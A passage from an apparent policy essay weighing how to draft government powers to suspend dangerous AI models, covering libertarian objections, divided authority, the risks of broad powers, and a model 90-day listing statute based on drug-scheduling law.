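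That seems right for governments that want to avoid court defeats, delay or embarrassment. Narrow drafting doesn't help against a government that defies judges, but refusing to grant a safety power wouldn't help much either, since such a government could seize a model without any statute. The sceptics' better point is that a government taking over the safety agency would gain its trained staff, years of files and copies of model weights, all of which would remain even if the legal limits lost their force overnight. Never letting the agency keep the weights would guard against that danger better than a law forbidding it to misuse them.

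### No powers, many hands or a free hand

Libertarian groups such as the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute are wary of giving regulators any new powers over technology. They have good historical arguments. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT in which a new technology causes wonder, then fear, then legislation. The resulting laws protect established companies and replace durable legal principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". Even Winter and Bullock, who reject a hands-off approach, think that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution.

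They reply that nobody would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market, and they suspect that people who want no AI regulation tacitly doubt that AI will become that dangerous. Refusing the government new powers also leaves its old ones in place, as Anthropic discovered in June. To be consistent, an opponent of new powers would also have to narrow export and procurement law, which is at least as hard as drafting a good safety statute.

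Leicht would spread authority among several bodies. He wants civilian agencies to share the work with intelligence agencies, because classified decisions escape political oversight. He also wants Congress to pass a law soon, even a minimal one, because legislators acting during a crisis tend to give the executive more power, as they did with the PATRIOT Act. Independent evaluators would do much of the testing. If they are better at it than the NSA, officials will find it harder to argue that only the NSA can be trusted to do it.

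Asterisk would add experts who work for Congress, which closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and technical help for state attorneys general. It acknowledges that dividing authority can slow good policy too. The effect also depends on how authority is divided. If any one of five bodies can halt a model alone, a minister needs to pressure only the weakest to get a halt, but if all five must agree, one can block an urgent order. A sensible compromise would let several bodies test models and see the evidence, but require two that answer to different people to approve a halt.

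Others would accept broad powers because the danger is so great. Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any limited benefit. The summer's breaches strengthened support for this view. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that current safeguards are "entirely inadequate". Anthropic's chief executive called for a pause in AI development to let safety research catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Somebody who expects a catastrophe within a few years can reasonably accept a few wrongful suspensions to help prevent it.

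A broad power doesn't oblige its holder to use it for safety. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. Leicht agrees with safety advocates who expect security officials to put deployment ahead of safety when politics favours it. Winter and Bullock add that halting AI development also has dangers, because powerful AI might help prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and authoritarian states would probably keep developing it.

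### A list that can grow for ninety days

Drug law has long faced the problem of the unlisted danger, because chemists can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result legally. Since 2011 British ministers have been able to ban a new drug for up to a year while scientific advisers study it. The US Drug Enforcement Administration can do so for two years, with a possible third, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. An AI statute could borrow the idea but take the decision away from ministers:

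> (1) The Safety Board may add a danger to the list for up to 90 days if two-thirds of its members find, from tests that it describes, that a model would materially increase the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident.
>
> (2) The Board must not add a danger that depends on what a model leads people to believe.
>
> (3) The Agency may suspend a release for up to 72 hours while the Board considers whether to add a danger.
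>
> (4) The addition lapses after 90 days unless the legislature enacts it. The Board must not add the same danger again.

Suppose this procedure would prevent four-fifths of the catastrophes that the loose power would prevent, but would raise the chance of misuse from 10% to 12%. On the earlier numbers, the chance of misuse would be 18 percentage points lower than under the loose power, and the chance of catastrophe only 0.2 points higher. Close wording would be the better choice unless a catastrophe were more than ninety times as bad as the misuse, compared with twenty times in the earlier example.

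The Board must be independent for this to work. The legislature could let the governing party, the opposition and the national science academy each choose some of the Board's members for fixed terms. Independence is harder to secure in the United States, where the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to dismiss officials. Congress could add a second check by requiring the court that reviews suspensions to confirm each addition within eight days.

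Temporary additions also tend to last. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2025. The danger may have justified this, but few legislators want to be blamed for letting a safety measure lapse. The 90-day limit would at least make them vote on a named danger, with the Board's tests available to them.
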